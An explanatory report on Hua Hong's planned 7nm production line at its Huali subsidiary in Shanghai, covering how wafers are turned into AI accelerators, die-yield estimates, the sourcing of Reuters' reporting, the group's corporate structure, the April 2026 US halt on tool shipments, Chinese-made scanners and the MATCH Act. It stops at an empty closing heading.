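# Hua Hong's planned 7nm output and China's supply of AI chips

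## How wafers become AI accelerators

Hua Hong Group is China's second-largest chipmaker. Its contract-manufacturing business, Huali Microelectronics, is preparing a line in Shanghai to make 7nm-class chips, the kind used as Chinese AI processors, and planned a capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn. How many AI accelerators that capacity could supply depends on how many working chips each wafer yields and on what else is needed to turn those chips into products.

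A wafer is a thin disc of silicon, 300 mm across in modern plants, on which a manufacturer builds many copies of a chip, called dies, at once. Most companies that design AI chips own no plant (a "fab") and pay a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. The largest foundry, Taiwan's TSMC, processes about 1.3 million wafers a month, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. That total includes wafers made with TSMC's oldest processes, which are no use for AI chips, so SMIC is a closer comparison for Huali's plan. SMIC is China's largest foundry and, as of a March 2026 Reuters report, was the only Chinese company making 7nm chips.

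### What "7nm" labels

Foundries group their manufacturing processes into generations, or nodes, and name each one with a length, such as 28nm, 14nm or 7nm, which is a label and not a measurement of the chip's features. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart a Huawei phone chip made on N+3, SMIC's third generation of 7nm-class process. The chip's finest metal wires repeat every 32.5 nm and its transistor gates every 57 nm. The wire spacing is tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's latest laptop processors, which are made on a far more advanced process, so processes can't be ranked by a single dimension.

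Transistor density is the more useful measure. Ahmad and Wagner say N+3 matches the density of TSMC's N6, a refinement of TSMC's 7nm process that is now several generations old. In a 2026 comparison of Huawei and Nvidia, the research group Epoch AI puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used to make Nvidia's Rubin accelerators.

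Density matters for AI because an accelerator's speed depends heavily on how many arithmetic units it has, and a die can only grow to about 850 mm². Beyond that size, adding more units requires a denser process or more dies in the package. Older processes also use more power for the same work. In the phone chip, Huawei's fastest processor core draws 4.5 watts but is slower on integer arithmetic than an Apple efficiency core that draws 1 watt. Ahmad and Wagner attribute this gap partly to the process and partly to Huawei's core design.

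### Printing 7nm-class chips without EUV

A fab builds a chip in layers, printing each layer's pattern with light. A machine called a scanner projects light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern, onto a light-sensitive film on the wafer. Etching then transfers the pattern into the material underneath. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 193 nm, and the immersion type puts water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5 nm light and print much finer lines in one exposure. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners and has never sold one to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

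Chinese foundries are limited to immersion DUV lithography. A single immersion exposure can print lines no closer than about 80 nm apart, measured center to center. SMIC's wires are 32.5 nm apart by the same measure, roughly two and a half times finer.

Foundries make up the difference with multipatterning, which forms one layer's pattern in several rounds of processing. The simplest version splits the pattern between two masks. The fab prints and etches the first half, then does the same for the second half in the gaps. A layer that needs three masks goes through the cycle three times.

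Another version needs only one exposure to make the lines. The fab prints a line, coats it with a thin film, and etches the film back until it remains only on the line's two sides. Removing the original line leaves two thin lines in its place. Doing this twice gives four, and Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC makes N+3's transistor fins this way, going from a pattern that repeats every 128 nm to one that repeats every 32 nm. Because the method produces only long parallel lines, the fab needs more exposures to cut them into circuits. An engineer in Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* estimated that quadrupling the lines on one layer and cutting them with three more masks could take 60 operations.

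TSMC and Intel both made 7nm products without EUV, as TechInsights' *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* notes, so the method is proven, but it is expensive. Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm Lithography Choices*, from around 2016, reports ASML's count that a 7nm process needs 34 lithography steps with immersion multipatterning and 9 with EUV alone. ASML had EUV machines to sell, so its figure deserves some caution. But imec, a Belgian research institute, reached a similar result in 2018. In its example, single-exposure EUV removed roughly 80% of the process steps. It also calculated that wafers cost about 20% less when EUV prints just the cuts and the vertical connections.

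The extra steps lengthen production. *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, published before 7nm production began, projected that a 7nm chip would need 80 to 85 mask layers, up from 40 to 50 at 28nm. Fabs take 1 to 1.5 days per layer on average, so a 7nm wafer spends between 80 days and about four months in the fab. An ASML manager quoted in the article thought EUV could cut this by at least a month.

The steps can also reduce yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. Each additional exposure has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres, and each additional etch or coating is another chance for a particle to cause a defect. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*, yield can collapse abruptly once misalignment in the metal wiring exceeds what the design tolerates, whereas faults in the transistor layers tend to degrade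 performance gradually.

### From blank wafer to finished accelerator

Vehicles on overhead rails carry wafers between machines in sealed pods of 25. An advanced logic process has 600 to 1,000 steps or more. The fab forms the transistors first and then the copper wiring above them, repeatedly using the same kinds of machine to coat, print, etch and clean. Wafers spend much of their time in the fab waiting. A scanner may take only a minute per wafer, but the pod cannot move on until all 25 are done.

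When the last layer is finished, a tester touches fine probes to each die and records which ones work. A saw then cuts the wafer into separate dies, and the working ones go to packaging.

Packaging is fairly routine for a phone chip but harder for an AI accelerator, because data must reach the accelerator's arithmetic units fast enough to keep them busy. Designers usually solve this with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, placed right beside the logic die. The thousands of tiny wires between them are too dense for an ordinary circuit board, so the logic dies and HBM stacks sit on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with copper wiring but no transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator joins two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks in this way. Huawei's Ascend 910C and 950 also use two logic dies each, so a given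 number of working dies supplies half as many accelerators as it would with one die each.

Some units fail after the dies have passed their test. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for chips built from several dies, calculates the overall yield of a conventional single-die chip by multiplying its wafer, die, packaging and final test yields. If each were 90%, only 66% of the potential chips would survive. The model treats packages with several dies separately because their assembly is more complicated than a single sequence of steps. One bad connection in such a package can also waste two good logic dies and all the memory beside them.

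### Estimating the good dies on a wafer

Two short formulas give a first estimate of how many working dies a wafer yields. Both appear in the appendix of *SIAM* (2021), a paper on simulating AI chips. The first gives the gross number of dies, N, before any losses to defects:

N ≈ πd²/(4S) − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. This overstates the count, because rectangular dies cannot fill a round wafer and those that overlap the rim are lost. The second term corrects for this by dividing the wafer's circumference, πd, by the diagonal of a square die, √(2S), which gives roughly the number of dies lost at the edge. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (Du, Huang and Zardini, 2026) uses the same formula for 300 mm wafers. The formula is approximate, and the exact count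 also depends on how elongated the die is. *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas* (de Vries, 2005) works out coefficients that bring formulas of this type closer to the exact count.

The second formula gives the yield, Y:

Y ≈ exp(−S·D)

D is the defect density, the average number of fatal defects per unit of area, and exp is the exponential function. S and D must use the same unit of area, so a die area in square millimetres must be divided by 100 if D is per square centimetre. S·D is the average number of fatal defects per die. If defects fall on the wafer at random, exp(−S·D) is the share of dies with no fatal defects. Multiplying N by Y gives the number of good dies.

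Large dies lose on both counts. Writing N(S) for the gross number of dies of area S, doubling the area gives

N(2S)·exp(−2S·D) < ½·N(S)·exp(−S·D)·exp(−S·D) < ½·N(S)·exp(−S·D)

and the right-hand side is half the original number of good dies. The first inequality holds because bigger dies waste more of the rim, and the second because a bigger die is more likely to catch a defect.

*Wafer-scale Computing* (2023) gives TSMC's 7nm process a defect density of 0.09 per square centimetre. At that density, around 60% of 510 mm² dies are free of defects. Epoch AI considers a less favourable case, which assumes a 70% yield for a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip. An 800 mm² die on the same process would then have a yield of 12%. The assumed yield implies a defect density of about 0.26 per square centimetre, nearly three times the TSMC figure. Huawei went from two logic dies of about 665 mm² in the 910C to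 two of about 400 mm² in the 950. Epoch AI thinks yield at SMIC is the likely reason, since TSMC reportedly made many of the older dies.

The exponential formula probably underestimates the yield of large dies. Defects tend to cluster, so several may fall on one die and leave its neighbours intact. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) prefers a model that allows for this, as do Du and colleagues, who write the yield as (1 + S·D/α)^(−α), where a smaller α means tighter clustering. With an average of one defect per die, the exponential formula gives a yield of 37%, and the clustered one gives 44% if α is 2. Designers can also include spare circuits, so that a die can still be sold if the defect falls in a part that has a spare. The exponential formula is simpler because it needs only one number about the process, though foundries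 usually don't publish even that.

### Capacity, wafer starts and finished chips

Reports about fabs usually give capacity in wafers per month, the number of wafers a line can start each month. A line may start fewer because orders are short or machines are down. A new line also uses some wafers for trial production, which helps tune the process but yields little or nothing to sell.

Chips are finished months after their wafers enter the fab. The time a wafer spends in the fab equals the number of wafers in process divided by the number started each month, so a line that starts 1,000 wafers a month and takes three months to process each one holds 3,000 unfinished wafers. Wafers take longer on new processes than on mature ones. Packaging and testing add more time, and Epoch AI assumes five months from wafer start to finished chip when it converts Chinese HBM production into Huawei accelerators.

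This delay makes a year-end capacity target a poor guide to the year's output. Suppose a line's capacity grows evenly from zero at the start of January to C wafers a month at the end of December. Multiplying the final figure by twelve gives 12C wafers, but the line can start only about 6C during the year. With a five-month delay, only the wafers started by the end of July, about 2C, become chips before the year ends. The same effect applies to memory. Epoch AI cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from domestic HBM by a factor of four after treating forecasts of HBM capacity as year-end figures and adding the five-month delay.

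A foundry's 7nm-class capacity doesn't all go to AI either. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, found that SMIC gave a relatively low share of its capacity to Huawei's accelerators, because smaller phone chips had better yields and made more commercial sense. They expected SMIC to produce enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older 910B, but expected Huawei to ship only about 805,000 accelerators of all types, some of them with dies from TSMC, because it could not get enough HBM for all the dies.

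## What was reported about Huali's 7nm line

The plan for a few thousand wafers a month comes from one news report, which Reuters published on 16 March 2026. Nobody had reported before then that Hua Hong was developing a 7nm process. The agency relied on people who knew about the project and refused to be named because the information wasn't public. It gave the number of sources behind each main claim:

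| Claim | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|
| Hua Hong Group has developed technology that can make AI chips, and Huali is readying a 7nm process at its Shanghai plant | Four |
| Huawei has collaborated with Hua Hong on the 7nm technology | Three |
| Huali plans an initial capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, and wants to expand later | Two |
| Biren, a Chinese designer of AI chips, is using the line for tape-out | One |
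| Research at Huali's Fab 6 began in 2025, with support from Chinese equipment makers including SiCarrier | One |

Reuters attributes the claims about Huawei, capacity and Biren to some "of the sources", so the people who made them are probably all among the original four. It calls the person who described the research at Fab 6 "a separate source", apparently a fifth. The evidence that the project exists is therefore stronger than the evidence for its size, which comes from two people.

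Hua Hong Group, Huali, Huawei, Biren and SiCarrier did not respond to Reuters. ASML, whose scanners SMIC uses for its 7nm chips, said it does not comment on deliveries.

The capacity target is also vague. "A few thousand" wafers a month could mean two thousand or five thousand, and any estimate of finished chips would vary in proportion. The sources gave neither a figure nor a date for the later expansion. In retelling the story, heise online changed the phrase to "several thousand", which sounds like more.

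### How far the line had got by March

Reuters reported that Hua Hong "has developed" the technology but that Huali "is readying" the process, so Huali was evidently not yet making 7nm chips for sale.

The phrase "test production underway" appears in the report only as a subheading. Dawn printed the same subheading in its copy, so it probably came from Reuters. The text beneath it covers the research at Fab 6, the capacity target and Biren's tape-out but doesn't mention test production, and Reuters cites no source for the phrase. Huali may well have been running test wafers, since a tape-out leads to physical prototypes, but a subheading is weaker evidence than a statement from a source. heise online went further, saying in its headline that Hua Hong was starting 7nm production, although in the article it expected production to ramp up only by the end of the year.

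Biren's tape-out is the most concrete sign of progress, although only one source reported it. In a tape-out, a designer sends a finished design to the fab to be made as a prototype. Biren would have needed a design kit, which contains the rules and component models for designing chips that the process can make. Huali must therefore have settled its process well enough for an outside company to design for it. The tape-out is weak evidence about yield, because a designer can test a chip with a handful of working prototypes.

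It also left little time for sales in 2026. Wafers usually spend 80 days to four months in the fab, so prototypes started on the day of the report would have come out between early June and mid-July. If Biren had then ordered production wafers immediately, they would have left the fab between late August and mid-November and would still have needed packaging. Fabs can rush a small batch of prototypes, but testing also takes time, and a design mistake would mean another round of prototypes.

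### What Reuters could not determine

Reuters could not find out how Hua Hong gained the capability, how efficiently it could make the chips, or which major equipment suppliers were involved.

The missing information about efficiency matters most for chip supply. Analysts told Reuters that SMIC's 7nm yields remained weak even though SMIC was already in production. Huali was still preparing for production, so its early yields could easily be worse.

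The timetable suggests that Huali had outside help. Research at Fab 6 began in 2025 and the capacity was due by the end of 2026, which gives Huali two years at most, and the most advanced process it publicly offers there is 22nm. Three sources said Huawei was collaborating, though Reuters did not report what Huawei contributed. heise online thought it plausible that Hua Hong was adopting SMIC's 7nm process, and noted that Huawei reportedly runs its own chip plants, also in cooperation with SMIC. heise online's suggestion is informed speculation, with no source inside either company.

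Huali has started from another organization's process before. In 2010, the year it was founded, it signed an agreement with imec to develop and transfer a 65nm process. Its engineers then built their own 55nm and 40nm processes on that base. Hua Hong Semiconductor (华虹半导体), a listed company in the same group, described this in its May 2026 reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange, *关于发行股份购买资产并募集配套资金暨关联交易申请的审核问询函回复*.

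According to the separate source, SiCarrier, a chipmaking equipment company backed by Huawei, was among the domestic suppliers that supported Huali's research, and it tested its equipment in 2025 at a facility in Shenzhen, a different city from Fab 6. Reuters did not report that Huali had installed SiCarrier's machines on the 7nm line or that the line could run without foreign machines.

Of the line's equipment, the lithography machines look least likely to be Chinese. heise online puts China's own lithography systems at the 28nm generation and suggests that Hua Hong might be using older ASML machines. Export rules also bar ASML from selling China the scanners that align most precisely. heise online gives the limit as 1.5 nm, while the best machines now align to within less than 1 nm. Multipatterning depends on this alignment, so the restriction can lower yield even when a fab has enough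 scanners. Dependence on foreign machines left the line vulnerable when the US government moved to stop tools from reaching Huali's fabs in April 2026.

### Fab 6 and the step from 28nm to 7nm

Fab 6 is the most advanced of Hua Hong Group's seven fabs. Reuters, citing the company's website, reported that Fab 6 makes logic chips on 22nm and 28nm processes and that Fab 5 makes chips at 40nm to 55nm.

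The figure of 38,000 wafers a month in Hua Hong Semiconductor's filings covers Huali's capacity at 65/55nm and 40nm, which matches Fab 5, so it doesn't indicate the size of Fab 6.

Reuters did not report whether Huali was converting existing 28nm capacity or adding machines in unused space. Either way, moving to 7nm requires changes to much more than the scanners. Hua Hong Semiconductor argues in its answers to the stock exchange that a fab's process generation is fixed when the plant is planned, and that moving below 40nm requires advances in film deposition, etching and lithography at the same time. The company had a reason to stress the difficulty, because it was trying to show that its older fabs do not compete with the group's advanced ones. But the technical point is sound, and it applies even more strongly to a move from 28nm to 7nm.

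A 28nm fab builds flat transistors and can print most layers in a single exposure. For 7nm, Huali has to build transistors with upright fins and print the finest layers by multipatterning. It could keep the building and any immersion scanners that align precisely enough, but each wafer would need far more etching and film deposition, so Huali would need more machines for both.

If Huali converts existing capacity, it will lose more 28nm wafers than it gains at 7nm. A 7nm chip needs about 1.6 to 2.1 times as many mask layers as a 28nm one. Based on layers alone, making 3,000 wafers a month at 7nm would take as much machine time as making roughly 4,800 to 6,400 at 28nm. This is a crude estimate, because some layers need more work than others, but the lost output is a reason to start small, since Chinese customers also buy the 22nm and 28nm chips that Fab 6 already makes.

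### Who owns the line

The company names are easy to confuse. Hua Hong Group is the parent, and Shanghai's state-asset regulator ultimately controls it. Hua Hong Semiconductor, listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai, renamed itself Hua Hong Grace Semiconductor in June 2026, according to its half-year report, 华虹宏力's *2026 年半年度报告* (2026).

Reuters uses "Huali Microelectronics" to mean the group's contract chipmaking business, including Fab 6, while the filings use it for one legal company. That company split in a demerger completed in August 2025. Shanghai Huali Integrated Circuit Manufacturing (Huali Integrated) was its subsidiary before the demerger and a separate company under the group's control afterwards.

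Hua Hong Grace bought the narrower Huali, Huali Microelectronics. Chen (2026), in *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake*, reported on 14 September that Hua Hong Grace had completed the share issue for a 97.4988% stake. The deal's financial adviser, 国泰海通, set out the terms in *关于华虹半导体有限公司发行股份购买资产并募集配套资金暨关联交易之独立财务顾问报告* (2026). The price was about 8.27 billion yuan, paid entirely in new shares. Hua Hong Group sold the largest stake, 63.5% of Huali, and three investment funds, including the second phase of China's national chip fund, sold the rest.

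The Shanghai exchange had asked whether the parent would still own other foundry businesses after the sale, and whether they would compete with the listed company. Hua Hong Semiconductor replied that the parent would keep one, which it named only as "Company A", and its subsidiaries. These companies work at nodes below 40nm and mostly make logic chips, whereas the listed company would have only 40nm and older processes. The reply also lists Huali Integrated and an unnamed "Company B" as chip manufacturers under the parent's control, which implies that both are subsidiaries of Company A.

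The reply does not name Fab 6, but a fab that makes 22nm and 28nm chips must fall on the parent's side of that boundary, and a 7nm line would too.

| Company | Fabs | Processes | Part of the listed company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua Hong Grace (formerly Hua Hong Semiconductor) | 1, 2, 3, 7 and 9 | 40nm and older | Yes |
| Huali Microelectronics, after the demerger | 5 | 65/55nm and 40nm | Yes, 97.4988% since September 2026 |
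| "Company A" and its subsidiaries | 6, judging by its processes | Below 40nm | No |

Investors in Hua Hong Grace therefore do not own the 7nm line. Hua Hong Semiconductor's shares rose 12% on the day Reuters published its report, but the purchase then under way would give the company only the older fab.

The boundary dates from the company's Shanghai listing. Hua Hong Group assigned advanced logic to Huali and specialty processes to the listed company, in an undertaking that the securities newspaper 中国证券报 (2023) printed in August 2023. Specialty processes improve a chip's structure for a particular job, such as handling high voltages or sensing light, rather than making its transistors as small as possible. Huali's 65/55nm process had counted as advanced logic in 2010, but by the 2020s it overlapped with what the listed company offered, an overlap that the acquisition removed.

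### What the 7.56 billion yuan is for

Along with the acquisition, Hua Hong Semiconductor planned to raise up to 7.56 billion yuan by selling shares to no more than 35 investors. The company's itemised plan for the money includes nothing for 7nm. Reuters, in an article about 7nm chips, described the money as funding for technological upgrades and research at Huali, which readers could easily mistake for funding of the 7nm line.

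The largest project, at 2.53 billion yuan, is a production line for back-side illumination. This step in making camera sensors lets light reach the detecting layer without first passing through the wiring. Another 765 million yuan would replace and upgrade ageing equipment. Huali would spend 562 million yuan on a process for power-management chips, including equipment and licensed designs. The remaining 3.7 billion yuan, almost half the total, would repay debt, supply working capital and cover the deal's fees.

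A little of this money could still reach the parent's side. Huali Integrated currently does the back-side illumination work for Huali, and Huali plans to buy some of the machines from it. These machines originally cost 559 million yuan, about 7% of the whole sum. Huali Integrated could spend the proceeds as it liked, but they would cover only a small part of the cost of an advanced line. The filings do not show who is paying for the 7nm equipment.

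### Why Huawei and Biren would want a second foundry

Biren has few alternatives. The US government put it on a trade blacklist in 2023, and it lost access to TSMC soon afterwards. That left SMIC, where Biren has to compete for 7nm capacity with much larger customers, above all Huawei.

Huawei has its own reasons to look beyond SMIC. Its AI chips share SMIC's 7nm-class capacity with its phone processors, including the Kirin 9030 (Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*). The pressure has grown since the Reuters report. In September 2026 Huawei brought forward its next AI processor, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027 and announced yearly upgrades through 2029, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Each new chip needs prototypes and trial wafers before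 volume production, and a second foundry could do some of that work while its capacity is still small. A second supplier would also reduce Huawei's exposure to problems at SMIC's fabs.

However, a chip designer cannot just send the same files to another foundry, because it designs each product around a particular process's design kit. Heise online's guess about SMIC's process therefore matters. If Huali has adopted something close to that process, Huawei could transfer existing designs with relatively little rework and use Huali as overflow capacity. If the process is different, Huali would be more useful for new designs. Biren had to adapt its designs anyway after it lost access to TSMC.

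Biren is in an awkward position at Huali because Huawei competes with it in AI chips and, according to three of the sources, is a partner in developing the process. Reuters did not report how Huali would divide its capacity between the two companies, and a few thousand wafers a month is not much to share. heise online expected the initial capacity to be enough mainly for small-scale production, and considered AI accelerators a possible focus because cost matters less for them than for phone processors. Accelerator buyers may tolerate a high cost per chip, but poor early yields would affect accelerators most because their dies are large.

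## The US halt on tools for Huali's fabs, and the line's progress since

In the week of 20 April 2026, five weeks after Reuters revealed the 7nm plan, the US Department of Commerce wrote to at least a handful of chip equipment companies, ordering them to halt certain shipments of tools and other materials to two Hua Hong fabs. Reuters reported the order, citing two unnamed people, in an article carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The sources believed that the leading US toolmakers, Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, were among the recipients. None of the three immediately responded to Reuters, and the department declined to comment. Their shares fell on the news, with Lam closing down 3.1% that Tuesday, KLA 4.7% and Applied 5.8%.

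The two sites are Fab 6, where Huali is preparing the 7nm line, and Fab 8a, which does not appear on Huali's website. Reuters' sources believed Fab 8a was still under construction and did not give its size or process. It is an obvious candidate for the later expansion that Huali wants, though no source has linked the two. A halt would probably hurt Fab 8a more than Fab 6, because an empty building still needs all its machines.

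### How an "is-informed" letter works

The US already restricted shipments of equipment to Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, but it is hard to know which fabs those are. Huali's website describes Fab 6 as a 28nm and 22nm plant, so a supplier could have treated it as one.

In an "is-informed" letter, the US Commerce Department tells a company that it needs a licence to ship particular items to a particular destination. The requirement takes effect without the lengthy process of writing a regulation. The company can still apply for a licence, but those shipments stop unless the department grants one.

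A letter is faster than a regulation but binds only its recipient instead of every exporter. In 2022 the department sent such letters to Nvidia and AMD about AI chips, and to Lam, Applied and KLA about tools for advanced Chinese fabs. It later turned those restrictions into rules that covered more companies. The Trump administration has used the letters fairly often, according to Reuters, but has not always followed them with regulations.

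### Huawei's plan to move production

Other sources told Reuters for the same April article that Huawei was planning to move part of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong. The article did not specify the volume, date or product. In March, Reuters had described Huawei only as a collaborator on the technology, not as a prospective customer.

The plan fits heise online's guess that Hua Hong was adopting SMIC's process but doesn't confirm it, because Huawei might place only new designs at Huali.

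Moving Huawei's accelerator production from SMIC to Huali would increase China's total supply only if SMIC used the freed capacity for more AI chips. If SMIC used it for phone processors instead, the number of accelerators would stay the same.

### What the three companies' machines do

The letters mainly target the steps around lithography. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry* (2026) lists the three companies' key products as etching, deposition and process-control tools. Lam and Applied both make etching machines, which remove material, and deposition machines, which add thin films. KLA specialises in process-control tools, which inspect wafers for defects and check that each layer has the right dimensions and lines up with the one below.

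A 7nm wafer goes through etching and deposition dozens of times, in a fixed order, so a fab without a suitable etcher for one layer can't finish any wafers. If a fab has every type of machine but too few of one, that type limits its output. A line with enough scanners for 5,000 wafers a month but enough etchers for 1,000 can make only 1,000. Huali is especially vulnerable to a shortage of etching and deposition tools because multipatterning uses them so heavily.

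A wafer can pass through the fab without inspection, but engineers would then discover many faults only when they tested the finished dies, up to four months after the wafer started. Each attempt to fix the process would take another few months. A fab that has run a process for years could tolerate some of this delay, but Huali still has to find out why its dies fail.

### Where replacements could come from

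Huali had some time to buy American machines before the letters went out. If Biren was using the line for a tape-out by March, Huali must have had, or expected to have soon, at least one machine for every step. But making prototypes takes far fewer machines than starting a few thousand wafers a month, and nobody has reported how many Huali had received.

Machines also need spare parts and visits from the maker's engineers. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that US companies may not service equipment in advanced Chinese fabs. The Netherlands and Japan let their companies do so, even for machines the companies could no longer sell to China. ASML can therefore maintain its scanners, and Tokyo Electron its etching and deposition tools, in fabs known to make advanced chips. Tokyo Electron is also the most obvious foreign alternative to Lam and Applied for new machines,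 subject to Japan's export rules.

Huali might also get tools through the US toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called the letters "overdue" and welcome, but told Reuters that they would have no effect unless they also covered shipments from those subsidiaries. Reuters did not report whether they do.

Hua Hong could also buy tools for its older fabs and move them. Its listed company, Hua Hong Grace, is adding capacity for 55,000 wafers a month in Wuxi at a cost of US$4.17 billion, according to a headline in DIGITIMES's *News tagged Hua Hong Semiconductor*. Reuters named only Fab 6 and Fab 8a as targets of the letters, so suppliers can presumably still equip Wuxi. No source accuses Hua Hong of diverting machines. Many tools that suit a specialty fab would not be precise enough for 7nm, but some etching, deposition and cleaning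 equipment might be.

Chinese toolmakers were growing quickly before the halt. Morales reports in *US stops exports of tools to China's number two chip maker* that Naura, AMEC, ACM Research and Piotech had record revenues in 2025. These companies are known mainly for etching, deposition and cleaning, so KLA's inspection machines may be harder to replace than Lam's or Applied's. DIGITIMES reported that Hua Hong Group signed strategic agreements with four Chinese equipment suppliers in October 2026, but such agreements are weak evidence that a particular machine can keep a 7nm process stable.

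### The Chinese immersion scanner

Lithography has long been the largest gap in China's own chipmaking equipment. In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed Shanghai company had begun making immersion DUV scanners, the type that Chinese foundries use for 7nm-class chips. According to The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, Reuters identified the company the next day as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology, and a Reuters source said it planned to make about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. ASML expects to ship 130 immersion scanners in 2026.

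Aishengna is a state-owned company founded in 2023 with 7 billion yuan of registered capital. Tom's Hardware reports that it absorbed engineering teams from the scanner maker SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a Huawei-affiliated startup. The first machines are for validation on production lines, not volume output. Reuters' source said they needed further testing and remained far from matching ASML's. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) adds that some critical parts come from Japan, late deliveries from suppliers had limited output, and qualifying a scanner on a live line can take months.

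Accounts of the deliveries conflict. The Information expected the first machines to reach SMIC, Hua Hong Semiconductor and the memory maker CXMT by the end of the year. But DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026), published three days after The Information's story, says Aishengna had already delivered its first five, for validation at 28nm. It is also unclear which fab would get Hua Hong's scanner, because journalists often use the listed company's name for the whole group. It could go to Fab 6 or to a fab unrelated to 7nm.

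Even one or two scanners would matter for a line of this size. If each wafer needed the 34 lithography steps in ASML's old count for a 7nm process, and each exposure took one minute, 3,000 wafers a month would require two or three machines running around the clock. With the 85 mask layers in the higher projection, the line would need about six, though older types of scanner could handle some of those layers. Huali may therefore be able to start with ASML machines it already has at Fab 6, provided they align precisely enough. Chinese scanners would matter more for later expansion, or if the Netherlands stopped ASML from servicing its machines.

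*China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Huawei is investing across the lithography supply chain and helping suppliers get their machines into fabs. SMIC and Huawei were testing the scanner that Yuliangsheng co-developed. It uses projection lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If so, China cannot count on a steady supply of the lenses, and building more scanners will depend on finding a domestic replacement.

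In November, SMEE made a stronger claim about domestic parts, saying that more than 90% of the key components in its wafer-fabrication scanners are Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). DIGITIMES's summary doesn't specify immersion machines, the kind Huali needs, so the claim may not apply to them.

In June, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted commercial-scale Chinese immersion lithography in the mid-2030s. That forecast could still be right despite the July news, because five machines that still need validation are not commercial scale. But production of 20 machines in 2027, if they worked reliably, would make the forecast look much too slow.

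### Does the halt slow the line?

Reuters reported that the restrictions could slow China's chipmaking drive but that Hua Hong might replace the tools with foreign or Chinese ones. Replacing them could still cause a real delay, because engineers tune each step to a particular machine. A different etcher means more test wafers and more months of trial production, even if it performs equally well. One of Reuters' sources expected US suppliers to lose billions of dollars in sales, especially if they had been supplying a fab that was under construction or converting to more advanced chips. That would be a lot of equipment to replace at short notice, though the estimate was not specific to Huali's 7nm line.

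The opposing case is that the letters came late, after Huali had been developing the process for at least several months, and still left too many Japanese and Chinese companies able to supply it. ASML argues more broadly that a forced cut-off would speed up China's own toolmaking, as 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) reports. The company has an obvious reason to say this, since China provides about 20% of its sales this year. The growth of Chinese toolmakers gives the argument some support, although that growth began before the April letters and mostly reflects years of earlier controls and state backing.

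Both arguments can be right about different stages of the project. A first line of a few thousand wafers a month needs relatively few machines, and Huali may have had many of them by April. Expanding that line, or equipping Fab 8a, would require far more of the etching and deposition tools that the letters cut off. The halt is therefore more likely to limit Huali's growth in 2027 and 2028 than to prevent it from starting production.

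### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, the month of the letters, members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act to close the remaining routes by law. The original bill covered every facility run by Hua Hong, SMIC, Huawei and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, according to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), one of its sponsors. The letters target only two sites. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* explains that lawmakers want to stop these companies from buying equipment for older fabs and later moving it to advanced ones.

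The bill would also give two allies, the Netherlands and Japan, 150 days to align their controls with Washington's. If they did not, the US would restrict their companies' equipment by claiming jurisdiction over foreign machines that use US software, technology or components. The supporters' main argument concerns servicing. FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for the bill, contends that DUV scanners need constant attention from the engineers who build them, and that ending that support could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years.

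Negotiators have since weakened that part. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), ASML and others would need US permission to service restricted tools in China but would not face an outright ban. The effect of this change depends on how often the Commerce Department grants permission.

The bill was close to passing in early December. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed. The final text was due within days, but Congress still had to pass it and the president still had to sign it.

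The Dutch government may resist even then. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the bill went "way too far" and that he would tell Washington not to enforce it (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). If the president signed the bill in December, the 150 days would end in May 2027, so the bill's provisions on allied equipment would come too late to affect Huali's 2026 target.

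### The state of the line in December 2026

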